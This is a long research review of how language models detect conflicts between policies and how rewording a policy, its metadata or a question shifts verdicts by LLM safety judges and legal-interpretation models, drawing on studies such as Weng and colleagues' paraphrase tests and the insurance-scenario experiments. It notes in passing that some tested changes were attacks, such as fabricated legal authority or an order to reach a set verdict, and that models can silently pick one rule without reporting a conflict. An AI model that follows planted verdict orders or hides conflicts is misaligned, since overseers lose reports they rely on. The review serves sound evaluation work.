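In all these experiments, the conflicting instructions appeared together in a fairly short prompt, but in real policies they can be hundreds of pages apart. *Policy Central* (Baker, Kuo and Pollas, 2026) measured how much this distance matters, using 302 pairs of passages from one American police department's roughly 84 policy documents. Of these pairs, 26 were conflicts, such as two hours of annual refresher training in one document and four in another.

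The more thorough system, built on Claude models, correctly labelled 23 of the 26 conflicts (88.5%) when given both passages. When it had to find the conflicts by checking every section of one document against every requirement in another, it caught 16 (61.5%). A cheaper system retrieved passages with similar meanings, then judged each pair. It retrieved the conflicting passage 57.1% of the time and judged conflicts correctly 73.1% of the time, so it would catch an estimated 41.8% of conflicts overall.

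Searching for similar passages is a poor way to find conflicting rules. One police rule said narcotics officers never wear uniform off duty, while another required uniform on extra-duty jobs, and neither was among the 20 passages most similar to the other. An agent that looks up policies by similarity could miss the anti-bribery policy in the same way. These percentages are rough because there were only 26 conflicts. Models also assigned most of the labels, and people checked only the disputed ones.

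False alarms were also common. When shown both passages, the thorough system called 57 pairs conflicts, but 34 of them were not. Baker and colleagues calculate that if conflicts were ten times rarer, as they might be in a full library, only about 6% of the pairs it flagged would be real conflicts.

*CLASH* (As Sami, Tang and colleagues, 2026) planted 100 contradictions in a local government's personnel policies and 50 in a university's. Given candidate pairs and the surrounding text, GPT-5.1 confirmed 76 of the local government's contradictions and 43 of the university's, with only five and six false alarms. In the local government's documents, the main models tested found 82–94% of contradictions within a single document but only 55–59% of those between documents. When GPT-5.1 rejected a real contradiction, it usually treated the two clauses as governing different situations. A model could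 easily make the same mistake in the gift example, because one rule refers to clients and the other to public bodies.

The researchers also tried rechecking only the pairs on which the model had low confidence. F1 barely changed for the local government (from 0.840 to 0.837) and fell for the university (from 0.869 to 0.672). Low confidence was not a useful filter for missed conflicts in this test, though that may be due as much to the rechecking method as to the confidence signal.

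Models were far worse at detecting conflicts between medical rules. In *Neuro-Symbolic Resolution of Recommendation Conflicts in Multimorbidity Clinical Guidelines*, Xie and Du (2026) drew 226 pairs of rules from 12 Chinese guidelines on SGLT2 inhibitors, which are drugs for diabetes, heart failure and kidney disease. Four general-purpose models found 8–19% of the 97 conflicts. GPT-5 had the highest F1 score, at 0.298.

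The models did especially badly where the conditions of two rules overlap only in part. For example, one rule recommends the drug for certain diabetics with kidney disease, and another rules it out for patients with symptomatic low blood pressure, so they conflict only for patients who fit both descriptions. The gift rules overlap in the same way. The handbook also covers gifts to private clients, and the anti-bribery policy also covers gifts above $250, so they can conflict only over gifts to public bodies that fall between the two documents' limits.

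Different definitions of conflict probably explain part of the difference from the police results. Xie and Du's examples of conflict include two metformin rules that a doctor could follow together, one to avoid the drug below a certain level of kidney function and one never to use it below a lower level. Many doctors would also treat a warning about low blood pressure as an exception to the general recommendation. A model that answers "no conflict" there may have sensibly put one rule ahead of the other without saying so. The treatment might well be right, but anyone who needed to review that choice wouldn't see it.

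### How well do personas stand in for policies?

The persona experiment resembles a policy conflict in the most important respect, because neither instruction takes priority over the other. Pandey's results suggest that models also fail to report conflicts between operating rules. The two situations differ in other ways, so the experiment's exact rates are a poor guide to policy conflicts.

Models probably recognize conflicts between policies less often than the 96% rate for opposing personas, because policies often disagree only about a narrow set of cases, while the personas disagree about almost everything. Policies also come with dates, issuing bodies and purposes that can justify preferring one, whereas nothing in the persona prompts made the buyer a better choice than the seller. Taking a side may therefore be correct when rules conflict, but the trigger fails if the model doesn't report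 the conflict.

More than half of the persona answers blended the two sides or presented both, but an agent deciding whether a manager may approve a gift has to choose "allowed" or "not allowed" unless it can escalate. The 45% rate of one-sided answers would presumably be much higher if models had to choose between those two options.

### Asking about the conflict separately

"Do these rules conflict?" and "What should be done?" need separate answers, because a conflict can be a reason to involve a person even when the agent is sure what should be done. Two rules can also conflict in general without affecting the case at hand. For example, if the gift cost $400, neither document would let the manager approve it alone, so the conflict wouldn't affect that decision.

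The first question should be whether the rules conflict in the particular case. In one of Baker and colleagues' prompts, the test is whether obeying one rule would breach the other in the same situation. Mitsui (2026) describes two coding rules that looked compatible in *Pinning Decisions Before Failure*. Models asked to reconcile the rules' texts found no problem in any of five attempts, but running the code on a recorded example exposed the clash at once. This was only one pair of rules, but conflicts between policies can also be missed when only their texts are compared.

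The agent's output also needs a separate field for reporting whether the rules conflict, because a tool call alone has no place for that answer. The agent could then escalate whenever it reports a conflict.

Asking has a cost. He and colleagues added a prompt telling models to check for conflicts and ask for clarification if they found any:

| | Asked about a real conflict, without the prompt | Asked about a real conflict, with the prompt | Asked when there was no conflict, with the prompt |
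|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 1% | 96% | 40% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0% | 96% | 53% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 7% | 82% | 28% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 2% | 84% | 22% |

With this prompt, the four models identified conflicts with F1 scores of 77–82%. They had scored 84–87% on the plain yes-or-no question, though on a somewhat different mix of conflicts. This is modest evidence that models detect conflicts better when asked about them separately than when the question is part of the task.

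Suppose 50 of every 1,000 requests involve a real conflict. At GPT-4o's rates, the agent would refer 48 of them to a person, along with 380 requests that involve no conflict, so only 11% of referrals would involve a real conflict. At Claude 3.5 Haiku's rates, it would refer 42 real conflicts and 209 false alarms, which raises that share to 17%. If a company scanned its policies in advance and settled the conflicts it found, the agent would face fewer real conflicts but raise almost as many false alarms.

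## Does rewording the rules change the verdict?

An agent that checks separately for conflicts still relies on the policy text, which companies often redraft. The legal department might reword a clause, or a new template might put every exception at the top of the page. If the redraft doesn't change the requirements, the agent should reach the same verdict on the same gift.

Suppose the anti-bribery policy reads: "Employees must not give staff of a public body a gift above $100 unless Compliance approves it." It could be redrafted in these ways:

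| Change | New text | Same requirement? |
|---|---|---|
| Voice | "Gifts above $100 must not be given to staff of a public body unless Compliance approves them." | Yes |
| Synonym for "must not" | "Employees are prohibited from giving staff of a public body a gift above $100 unless Compliance approves it." | Yes |
| Exception moved to the front | "If Compliance approves, employees may give staff of a public body a gift above $100. Otherwise they must not." | Probably |
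| Weaker verb | "Employees should avoid giving staff of a public body a gift above $100 unless Compliance approves it." | No |

"Should avoid" turns a ban into advice, and an agent could reasonably let the handbook's explicit permission prevail over advice.

The moved exception gets only a "probably" because the two wordings can differ in logic. "Must not, unless Compliance approves" makes approval necessary but leaves open whether the gift needs anything else, while "If Compliance approves, employees may" suggests that approval is enough. A redraft like that could create a rule conflict. If the handbook forbids client gifts without a manager's approval, that rule is compatible with also requiring approval from Compliance. If the handbook instead reads "With a manager's approval, employees may give client gifts", it seems to permit gifts that the anti-bribery policy forbids.

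### Five hundred records and a reworded policy

Weng and colleagues tested rewrites of this kind on models that judge whether an AI agent behaved safely. Their policy lists six grounds for a verdict of "unsafe", such as sharing user data without authorization. Any one ground is enough, so the rules don't conflict. The results therefore show only how models react to rewording in this simpler setting.

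The researchers drew 500 records of agents at work from two public collections, ASSEBench and R-Judge. GPT-5.4-mini judged all 500, while Claude Haiku 4.5 and DeepSeek-V3.2 each judged 200. Gemini 3 Flash judged 300, but malformed output left only 245 usable judgments.

A model that was not under test then rewrote the policy in five ways. Three rewrites were meant to keep its meaning. One changed the voice or clause order, one used synonyms, and one moved exceptions to the front. The other two deliberately shifted the meaning, one by weakening "must not" to "should avoid" and the other by describing safe behavior before unsafe behavior.

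Three annotators compared rewrites with the original on six dimensions of meaning:

- how strong the obligation is
- which behavior it covers
- which exceptions apply
- who has to justify the action
- what the default verdict is when the facts are uncertain
- how serious a risk must be to count as unsafe

A rewrite counted as equivalent only if all three annotators found all six dimensions unchanged. On the first try, 97% of the rewrites meant to be equivalent passed, and the researchers regenerated the rest until those passed too.

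This procedure is strict, but the worked examples leave some doubt about whether the rewrites preserve meaning. One synonym rewrite replaces "verified authorization" with "confirmed consent". Consent normally comes from the person whose data it is, while authorization could come from a manager, so a judge that reacts to the change is arguably responding correctly to a difference in meaning.

Each judge saw every record three times under the original policy and once under each rewrite. These are the excess flip rates:

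| Rewrite | GPT-5.4-mini | Claude Haiku 4.5 | DeepSeek-V3.2 | Gemini 3 Flash | GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Voice or clause order | 1.3% | 3.5% | 1.2% | 10.4% | 0.0% |
| Synonyms | −0.6% | 1.1% | 0.6% | 5.8% | −1.5% |
| Exception moved | 2.7% | 6.4% | 9.1% | 6.6% | −0.8% |
| *All three equivalent rewrites* | 1.1% | 3.6% | 3.5% | 7.6% | −0.8% |
| "Should avoid" | 1.0% | 4.9% | −2.5% | 6.1% | 1.2% |
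| Safe behavior first | 0.5% | 6.8% | 3.0% | 9.7% | 0.6% |
| *Rerun noise* | 6.8% | 0.7% | 5.0% | 1.1% | 6.3% |

(GPT-5.6 Sol, the flagship of its family, was a later addition on 200 records.)

Moving an exception changed up to 9.1% of verdicts beyond rerun noise, with the highest rate in DeepSeek. Weng and colleagues call moved exceptions the universal weakness, but the largest figure in the table is Gemini's 10.4% for a change of voice or clause order. When the researchers later collected new verdicts under the same policy, Gemini's figure fell to 2.1%, while DeepSeek's for moved exceptions was 9.5%. The companies that host the models may have updated them in between. DeepSeek's result is more trustworthy because it repeated, although its 95% confidence interval runs from 3.2% to 14.6%. In a third set of records, moving an exception again changed more of DeepSeek's and Claude Haiku's verdicts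 than any other rewrite that kept the rules' meaning, but the rates were lower, at 4.1% and 4.6%.

In one of DeepSeek's flips, an agent had found copyrighted public-health material and republished it in a blog post. DeepSeek returned "safe" in all three runs under the original policy, and again after the change of voice, calling the task benign and educational. When the policy was reworded with synonyms or its exception was moved, DeepSeek returned "unsafe" on the grounds that the agent had not verified its authorization to use the material. A trigger that measured confidence by agreement across repeated runs would have scored the original verdict at 1.0 and let it through.

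Oddly, weakening the verb affected all four original judges less than moving the exception did. This may be partly because annotators found a change of meaning in only 70% of the rewrites meant to contain one. Many records probably also deserve the same verdict under either verb. For example, an agent that leaks a customer's data has not "avoided" leaking it.

### Loosening the policy for real

In the other half of their test, the researchers replaced a strict policy with a lenient one that covered the same six grounds. The strict version used phrases such as "no exceptions" and included an instruction to choose "unsafe" when in doubt. The lenient version required violations to be clear and significant and included an instruction to lean toward "safe" in borderline cases. Each model judged 200 ASSEBench records under both policies.

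| Judge | Verdicts changed | On clear cases | On ambiguous cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 70.5% | 68.0% | 78.0% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 61.5% | 58.7% | 70.0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 35.0% | 30.0% | 50.0% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 32.0% | 31.3% | 34.0% |

Of the 398 changes, 397 went from "unsafe" to "safe", as one would expect. GPT-5.6 Sol changed 59% of its verdicts, all in that direction.

Weng and colleagues conclude that judges respond to real and cosmetic changes with "comparable strength" and cannot tell them apart, but the judges look better than that in the paper's own results. After subtracting rerun noise, the loosened policy changed about three times as many verdicts as the most disruptive equivalent rewrite for Gemini, five times as many for Claude Haiku, seven for DeepSeek and twenty for GPT-5.4-mini. Only the swap to "should avoid" had an effect comparable to that of the equivalent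 rewrites. The loosened policy also included an explicit instruction about borderline cases, which is a much stronger signal than a softer verb.

The column for clear cases is more worrying. ASSEBench gives each record two human labels, one under a strict standard and one under a lenient standard, and a case counts as clear if the two labels agree. The models changed 30–68% of their verdicts on these cases. Some of these changes may be legitimate, because the benchmark's two standards may differ less than the two policies the models read. Still, a company that softens a rule to help with borderline requests could find its agent also approving requests that were not borderline.

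### A version number in the margin

Policies also contain text that isn't part of any rule, such as a version number, a review date or the name of a committee. When the researchers inserted metadata like this, 10.5% of GPT-5.4-mini's verdicts changed, along with 5.0% of DeepSeek's, 3.5% of Claude Haiku's and 2.5% of Gemini's. These rates include rerun noise. DeepSeek's rate equals its rerun noise, and GPT-5.4-mini's is about 4 percentage points above its own.

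The direction of the changes is better evidence of a real effect. Across the four models, 35 of the 43 changed verdicts went from "safe" to "unsafe". Weng and colleagues suggest that models take official-looking headers as a sign of strictness. If so, adding "v2.3, reviewed by the Audit Committee" to the anti-bribery policy might make an agent slightly more likely to refuse the hospital gift.

### Flips on clear cases

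If people disagree about a case, a model that flips its verdict after a rewording may be reflecting real uncertainty. Weng and colleagues therefore counted the flips they considered unreasonable, those where the case was clear and the rewrite was equivalent. These made up 18–43% of all flips, depending on the judge.

The researchers treat that range as an upper bound because moving an exception to the front may make an obligation more salient. Without the moved exceptions, the range is 15–34%. The researchers argue that moving an exception still shouldn't change the verdict, since the order of clauses in their policy implies no priority. That argument would be weaker for a rule conflict where no stated priority settles which rule governs, because a careful human might well take placement as a hint about what the drafters cared about most.

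A bigger problem is that the 18–43% depends heavily on which cases each model judged. The Claude Haiku and DeepSeek samples contained 100 clear and 50 ambiguous cases, and three of the five rewrites were equivalent. If flips fell at random, 2/3 × 3/5 = 40% of them would count as unreasonable. GPT-5.4-mini had equal numbers of clear and ambiguous cases, so its figure would be 30%.

| Judge | Unreasonable share if flips fell at random | Observed share | Excess flip rate on clear cases |
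|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-mini | 30% | 18% | 2.7% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 40% | 31% | 3.3% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 40% | 43% | 3.7% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | about 45% | 29% | 6.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 40% | 31% | not given |

The last column answers the question properly, because it counts only clear cases and equivalent rewrites and subtracts rerun noise. All four available figures are distinguishable from zero. So rewording does change verdicts on clear cases in these smaller models, at a rate of roughly 3–7%. (If every malformed answer counts as a flip, Gemini's rate is 21.5%.)

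Calling a case "clear" because two labels agree is also generous. The republished blog post counts as clear, though many copyright lawyers would argue about it.

### Is the frontier result just noise?

GPT-5.6 Sol showed no excess verdict flips when the rules were reworded without changing their meaning, but 31% of its flips were unreasonable by the researchers' definition. The researchers conclude that greater capability makes a judge less sensitive to rewording but does not eliminate the failures.

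The 31% figure doesn't support the second half of that claim, because it isn't evidence that wording had an effect. Rerun noise alone would have produced 40% if it were spread evenly over the cases, and we would expect a somewhat lower figure if the noise fell a little more often on ambiguous cases.

Weng and colleagues combine their tests into a score from 0 to 1, on which GPT-5.6 Sol gets 0.54 and GPT-5.4-mini gets 0.70. The same 31% accounts for GPT-5.6 Sol's entire deduction. GPT-5.4-mini scores higher partly because its sample had more ambiguous cases.

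But this test could have missed a small sensitivity to wording in GPT-5.6 Sol, partly because of its sample size. GPT-5.6 Sol judged 200 records. By the researchers' calculation, that is enough to detect an excess flip rate of 5%, which takes about 185 records, but not 3%, which takes 477.

The subtraction also probably removes too much. The researchers measure noise by comparing single runs with each other, but they count flips against the majority verdict of the three original runs, which varies less than a single run. If the model gives its less common verdict on a case 10% of the time, two single runs disagree with probability 2 × 0.1 × 0.9 = 18%, while a single run disagrees with the majority of three about 12% of the time. A rewrite that had no effect would then show an excess of −6 points on that case. If most of GPT-5.6 Sol's noise came from cases like this, it would score about −2%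 overall if wording had no effect. Its actual score was −0.8%, so rewording could have a real effect of about one point, which is well within the margin of error.

The best interpretation is that GPT-5.6 Sol's verdicts are noisy, and rewording the rules has not been shown to change them. Measuring the excess flip rate for its clear cases on a larger sample would settle whether it does.

### Other cases, other policies

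The judges mostly flipped on different cases. For every pair of the original four judges, both flipped on less than 20% of the cases where at least one did, and for two pairs the share was below 5%. A company therefore can't expect a list of fragile cases compiled with one model to hold for another.

A ranking of models under one policy can't be relied on for another either. The researchers wrote a second policy based on ASSEBench's own risk categories and had annotators certify 750 new rewrites for 150 records. GPT-5.4-mini, the steadiest of the four models under the original policy, became the least steady, with an excess flip rate of 6.1% under equivalent rewrites. Claude Haiku's rate fell from 3.6% to 0.5% and Gemini's from 7.6% to 1.9%. DeepSeek's rate barely changed, at 4.3%, and was again highest for rewrites that moved an exception, at 7.2%.

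Some of the reshuffling was to be expected, because three of the judges were nearly tied under the original policy. On ASSEBench records alone, GPT-5.4-mini, Claude Haiku and DeepSeek had scored between 3.2% and 3.6%. Weng and colleagues' advice to test a judge on the policy it will actually apply still holds, including for a company choosing a model to enforce its gift rules.

### Which changes matter in law?

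Legal researchers have built similar two-sided tests. *Which Changes Matter?* (Chen, Cai and colleagues, 2026) sorts possible changes to a Chinese criminal case by whether they should alter the outcome. Intent, the amount of money involved and a claim of self-defense should matter, but the defendant's gender, the level of the court, a paraphrase of the facts and a reference to a statute that doesn't apply should not.

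GPT-5.2 responded fairly well when the researchers edited the facts so that different statutes applied, and its predicted statutes scored 0.74 out of 1 against the new correct answer. It did very badly at ignoring irrelevant changes, keeping the same prediction in only about 6% of cases.

The 6% figure is weak evidence about honest redrafting, because the irrelevant changes in this experiment were attacks, such as a fabricated legal authority or an order to reach a particular verdict. The measure was also strict, since each prediction was a set of statute numbers and adding or dropping a single one counted as a change. Chen and colleagues improved both results with a system that translates statutes into logical conditions and has a conventional program check them. It scored 0.84 on relevant changes and kept its prediction under attack 26% of the time, which is still poor.

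Unlike those two experiments, *LawShift* (Han, Yang and colleagues, 2025) changed the text of the statutes, using 31 types of revision, to see whether predicted judgments would follow. It reports that the five models it covers showed "significant limitations in their response to legal updates".

Newer models are better at this but still unreliable. *WuYu-EnvLE-Bench* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) includes a task on Chinese environmental enforcement that presents the same facts under an original provision and an altered one. The conclusion should not change if the alteration is irrelevant. GPT-5.5 scored 76.9 out of 100, Qwen3.7 Max 75.0 and DeepSeek V4-Pro 71.2.

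A model can also appear to apply a new rule without responding to the change. Sadhu, Arora and Seth (2026), in *Cited but Not Consulted*, kept the facts of human-rights cases fixed and swapped the provision in question. For instance, they asked whether the facts violated the right to private and family life, and then whether the same facts violated the ban on torture. Across five small open models, swapping the provision changed 31–59% of verdicts, while rephrasing the question alone changed 14–23%. These figures don't show how many verdicts should have changed, since the same facts may violate both provisions or neither.

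A test on confidentiality agreements avoids that difficulty. The researchers asked models whether an agreement imposed one obligation and then whether it imposed another, and separately examined the cases where the right answers differed. A model that followed the text would change its verdict in all of these cases. The models did so in 50–67% of them, though there were only twelve cases per model. The prompt also required the models to name the clause they relied on, and they named the relevant one in 70–100% of answers. An agent that cites the anti-bribery policy when it rules on the hospital gift may therefore not have based its verdict on that policy.

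## Does rewording the question or reordering the options change the verdict?

After the policy text is final, a developer still has to word the question the model will answer about it. For the hospital gift, the developer could ask "May the manager approve this gift without Compliance, yes or no?", end the question with "no or yes", or ask whether the manager must go to Compliance. A multiple-choice version could list "allowed" as option A or option B. None of these choices changes the rules or the facts, so the verdict should stay the same.

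If neither document settles the matter, a careful reader could answer "no" to both "Do the rules allow this?" and "Do the rules bar this?", so the two questions aren't exact opposites. Asking whether the manager may approve the gift alone avoids this problem, because the manager either may or may not.

### Nine ways to ask about an insurance claim

*Prompting from the bench* (Purushothama, Min and colleagues, 2025) is a large test of how a question's form affects models' answers to interpretive questions. It uses 138 short insurance scenarios that Waldon and colleagues had asked people about in an earlier study. In one, a policy covers "car accessories (while in or on the car)", and a minor accident damages the driver's GPS unit. The model has to decide whether the driver is covered, which depends on whether a GPS unit is an accessory.

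The researchers gave 15 models every scenario in nine forms and took the verdict from the probabilities of the answer's first token. Fourteen are open models, from GPT-2 up to Llama models with 70 billion parameters, and the fifteenth is a 2023 version of GPT-4. These are older models with limited or no training beyond the initial stage on raw text, and none reasons before it answers. The results are therefore a poor guide to how often a 2026 agent would change its verdict, but they show clearly how the changes come about.

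Each pairing of a model with a scenario produced nine verdicts. All nine agreed in only 9 of the 2,070 pairings. The researchers also counted how often each form gave the minority verdict, the one that most of the other forms contradicted:

| Form of the question | Share of pairings in which it gave the minority verdict |
|---|---|
| Is John covered, yes or no? | 9% |
| Is John covered, no or yes? | 13% |
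| Is John not covered, yes or no? | 24% |
| Options: A. not covered, B. covered | 24% |
| Do you agree that John is covered? | 24% |
| Options: A. covered, B. not covered | 39% |
| Do you disagree that John is not covered? | 44% |
| Do you agree that John is not covered? | 50% |
| Do you disagree that John is covered? | 61% |

Based on the counts, two of the nine forms picked at random would produce different verdicts 47% of the time, averaged over all models and scenarios. Verdicts decided by coin toss would differ 50% of the time.

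GPT-4 was much more consistent. At least seven of its nine verdicts agreed in 125 of the 138 scenarios, but all nine agreed in only five. Two randomly chosen forms of the question would give different verdicts 31% of the time. Some of that disagreement may be noise, since GPT-4 is a hosted model whose answers can vary when the same prompt is rerun, and the researchers did not subtract this variation.

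Questions with double negatives, such as whether the model disagrees that a gift is not allowed, confuse people too and are unlikely to appear in a real agent. Purushothama and colleagues therefore repeated the count without the four question forms that most often gave the minority verdict. GPT-4 was then unanimous in 92 of 138 scenarios (67%), and two randomly chosen forms would give different verdicts 14% of the time. Across all models, unanimity rose to 34%.

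Some of this rise was guaranteed because the researchers dropped the forms that had performed worst. One of the four dropped forms was the ordinary two-option menu with "covered" as A, which a developer might well use.

### Saying "yes" to everything

A model can fail this test because its answers depend too little on the wording. Suppose a model always answers "yes" to yes-or-no questions and always picks A from a menu. "Yes" means "covered" in four of the seven yes-or-no forms and "not covered" in the other three. A means "covered" in one of the two menus and "not covered" in the other, so the model's verdicts split five to four in every scenario, whatever the policy covers. A model that always answers "no" also splits five to four.

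The smallest instruction-tuned Llama model had this split in 129 of the 138 scenarios. On the plain yes-or-no question, it answered "covered" for every policyholder. Two other models also gave the same verdict on that question in all 138 scenarios, though one of them always answered "not covered". Six of the 15 models gave the same verdict at least 92% of the time.

Agreement between forms is also not enough because a model can give the same answer whatever the facts. On the plain question, the untuned version of that same small Llama answered that every policyholder was covered. After the researchers dropped the four worst forms, its answers were unanimous in 109 scenarios, compared with 92 for GPT-4. Judged on agreement alone, it would be the better choice for an escalation trigger.

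Preferences for "yes" or "no" also appear in more capable models. Cheung, Maier and Lieder (2025), in *Large language models show amplified cognitive biases in moral decision-making*, gave models and people the same moral dilemmas and reversed the question. Most models tended to answer "no", so their advice changed with the wording, while people showed no such tendency. The bias appeared in models fine-tuned as chatbots but not in their untuned counterparts, so it probably comes from the fine-tuning.

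An agent with this bias could answer "no" when a manager asks "Can I approve this gift myself?" and also "no" to "Do I need Compliance for this gift?" The second answer lets the gift through. The agent could give both answers with high confidence, and a trigger that receives only one of the questions could not detect the contradiction.

### Swapping only the order

Two pairs of forms in the insurance test differ only in the order of the options. The minority counts give a range for the effect of order, because when two forms give different verdicts, exactly one of them is in the minority. "Yes or no" was in the minority 188 times and "no or yes" 275 times, so the two forms disagreed in at least 87 pairings (4%) and at most 463 (22%).

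Order mattered more in the lettered menus. "Covered" was in the minority 809 times as option A and 493 times as option B. Swapping the letters therefore changed the verdict in at least 316 of the 2,070 pairings (15%), and possibly in many more.

These limits pool all 15 models, including the ones whose verdict on a lettered menu depends entirely on the order of the options. There is less evidence on the effect of order alone for models from 2025 and 2026. The persona experiment described earlier found that listing one persona first had little effect on average, though individual pairs moved in opposite directions. A company can check its own menu cheaply by running old requests with the options in both orders.

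### Do the answers match people's?

A model can give a consistent verdict that few people would share. Waldon and colleagues had collected about 30 human judgments per scenario, so Purushothama and colleagues could compare the models' probabilities with the share of people who considered the policyholder covered.

GPT-4 matched people best on the plain yes-or-no question, where its probabilities accounted for 60% of the variation in human opinion ($R^2 = 0.60$). The large instruction-tuned Llama reached 52%, and no other model got above 27%. The match also depended on the form of the question. On one form, the large Llama tended to give "covered" a higher probability when fewer people said it.

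With a cutoff tuned on the human answers themselves, GPT-4's probabilities gave the majority verdict in 83% of scenarios, compared with 61% for always answering "covered". In work that Purushothama and colleagues discuss, Martínez (2025) found that GPT-4 agreed with the majority of laypeople on 78% of items based on disputes from real court cases. He considers this a good result because judges, lawyers and laypeople also disagree with each other. Purushothama and colleagues object that a judge should hesitate to rely on a system that is wrong a fifth of the time and gives no well-calibrated warning. An escalation trigger is supposed to supply that warning.

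In one scenario, a sculptor fills her upstairs bathtub with paint, the tub cracks, and paint ruins the walls. Her policy covers a sudden flow of "water from an internal source". Only 17% of people thought she was covered, but GPT-4 put the probability of "covered" 85 percentage points above that of "not covered". The prompt had drawn attention to the phrase "internal source", so GPT-4 may have judged only whether the bathtub was internal and overlooked that paint is not water. A trigger that flags verdicts with low token probabilities would not have flagged this one.

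People could also choose "can't decide", which the models could not. The experiment therefore doesn't show which scenarios a model would have escalated.

### Two thousand paraphrases and twenty reruns

In *Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models Are Unreliable Judges* (2025), Jonathan Choi had a model write 2,000 paraphrases of each of five contract disputes, then compared the probabilities that other models gave to the two possible answers. He concluded that the models' judgments are highly sensitive to phrasing. The paraphrases reword the whole scenario, including the question and the disputed term. Purushothama and colleagues note that some change the wording substantially, so a few of the changed verdicts may be justified.

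The five disputes came from earlier work by the law professors Yonathan Arbel and David Hoffman, who favor using models to interpret contracts. Arbel and Hoffman (2026), in *Generative Gap Filling*, reply that Choi reports how widely the probabilities spread but not how often the verdict changes. They calculated that from his figures for GPT-4.1:

| Dispute | Paraphrases that change GPT-4.1's verdict |
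|---|---|
| First | at most 1.8% |
| Second | at most 3.0% |
| Third | 2–9% |
| Fourth | 28–52% |
| Fifth | 31–47% |

(The numbering here is not Choi's.) Arbel and Hoffman have a stake in the outcome, but the pattern is plausible because verdicts should be least stable where the model is nearly undecided, just as escalation decisions are least stable near the threshold. Arbel and Hoffman find the result reassuring because all five disputes were hard enough to reach an appeals court. It is less reassuring for rule conflicts, because those are hard cases too and the wording determined the verdict a third to a half of the time in two of the five disputes.

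Choi's second measure of confidence sometimes disagreed sharply with the first. For one dispute, Arbel and Hoffman calculated from token probabilities that at least 28% of paraphrases change the verdict, but from the other measure that at most 3.5% do. Whether a case looks unstable can therefore depend on which measure a developer uses.

Language models can give different answers to the same hard legal question even when the wording stays the same. In *LLMs Provide Unstable Answers to Legal Questions*, Blair-Stanek and Van Durme (2025) prepared five-paragraph summaries of 500 federal appeals on which the judges had disagreed, including the best arguments for each side. They ran each one 20 times with identical text at temperature zero and called a model unstable on a question if its answers didn't all favor the same party. Claude 3.5 Sonnet was unstable on 10.6% of the questions, GPT-4o on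 43.0% and Gemini 1.5 Pro on 50.4%. OpenAI's o1, an early reasoning model, was unstable on 14 of the 50 questions it received, although its temperature was fixed at 1, which adds randomness.

These rates make the models look less consistent than they are, because 20 runs give a rare answer many chances to appear. If a model gives its less common answer to a question 5% of the time, the question has a 64% chance of counting as unstable, but any two runs will disagree only 9.5% of the time. For GPT-4o and Gemini, a disproportionate number of the unstable questions had nearly unanimous answers.

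A legal expert read pairs of contradictory answers from the same model and found no unsound analysis in any of them. The model had weighed the arguments differently. A reviewer in Compliance who sees only one answer would find the problem hard to spot, since either would look competent. The models were also mostly unstable on different questions. All three were unstable on only 24 of the 500, about twice the number expected by chance. Weng and colleagues found a similarly small overlap between models when they reworded a safety policy.

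### Newer models

Petersen, Purushothama and Schneider (2026) followed up the insurance test with GPT-5 in *Sense and Sensitivity*. They collected new human judgments on similar scenarios and used fewer question forms. With reasoning turned on, GPT-5 was relatively robust to the form of the question, but its answers still matched people's imperfectly. Reasoning plausibly helps with question form because it lets a model work out what "disagree that John is not covered" means before answering "yes" or "no", but it wouldn't necessarily bring the model's interpretation of "accessory" closer to people's.

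Rewording still affects other kinds of judgment in newer models. *JudgeSense* (2026) tests 25 models that grade text. It compares how well each model's judgments agree across paraphrased prompts with how well they agree when the same prompt is repeated. A score of 1 means perfect agreement.

| | Factual accuracy: paraphrased / identical | Coherence: paraphrased / identical |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 0.96 / 0.99 | 0.74 / 0.92 |
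| Claude Haiku | 0.96 / 1.00 | 0.79 / 1.00 |
| Gemini Flash | 0.90 / 1.00 | 0.69 / 0.99 |

Paraphrasing lowered Claude Opus 4.7's agreement by three points on factual accuracy but by 18 points on coherence. Coherence is a matter of degree, as is whether a hospital gets enough public money to count as a "public body". The models' verdicts on policy questions may therefore depend more on wording than their steadiness on factual questions suggests.

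*Beyond Expert Benchmarks* rewrites legal test questions in lay language, in both a calm and a distressed version. The effect of the rewording varied widely among three frontier models, and one was almost completely unaffected. A company therefore can't assume that a capable model will treat a manager's panicked message the same as a tidy one from the legal department, but it may be able to find a model that does.

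### Is the instability an artifact of scoring?

In *Flaw or Artifact?*, Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025) argue that researchers have exaggerated how sensitive models are to prompts. Many tests compare the probabilities of fixed answer options or look for an exact string. A model that gives the right answer in unexpected words then gets no credit, and because different prompts elicit different words, its score can vary with the prompt even when its answers are right.

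In one study, researchers gave seven models questions from six benchmarks, using 12 prompt templates that varied the instructions and the format of the options. When they scored Gemma-2 by option probabilities on one set of science questions, its accuracy ranged from 25% to 90% across templates, with a standard deviation of 28 percentage points. The standard deviation fell to half a percentage point when another model judged whether each answer matched the correct one in meaning.

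This is strong evidence that average accuracy is steadier than it looks, but individual answers still moved. Human annotators checked 50 questions from each benchmark, and all 12 templates gave the same result, right or wrong, on only 73% of them. On the hardest science questions, the figure was 52%. Gains on some questions offset losses on others, which leaves a benchmark score intact. It doesn't help the manager whose gift request is one of the questions that moved. (Unanimity across 12 templates is a demanding standard, though, since one stray answer breaks it.)

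The insurance test could have the flaw that Hua and colleagues describe, because it also relies on probabilities. Purushothama and colleagues checked this by reading all 1,242 responses from the large untuned Llama, and found that the first token gave the wrong verdict in only 10. But the check didn't cover GPT-4 or the instruction-tuned models. Arbel and Hoffman cite research on such models in which the first token and the written answer disagreed more than 60% of the time. This scoring method may therefore have inflated some of the instability, though it can't explain Blair-Stanek and Van Durme's results, which come from full written answers.

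A developer can run into the same problem if an agent's trigger uses the first token's probability but the agent acts on its written answer. The confidence may then be for a different verdict from the one in the written answer.

### The dispute over asking models what contracts mean

Legal scholars have argued about these results because some want courts to use models as evidence of meaning. Arbel and Hoffman proposed this for contracts in *Generative Interpretation* (2024). In one of their cases, the central dispute was whether "other affiliates" in a royalty agreement included affiliates that came into existence after the signing. Models interpreted the phrase as including them.

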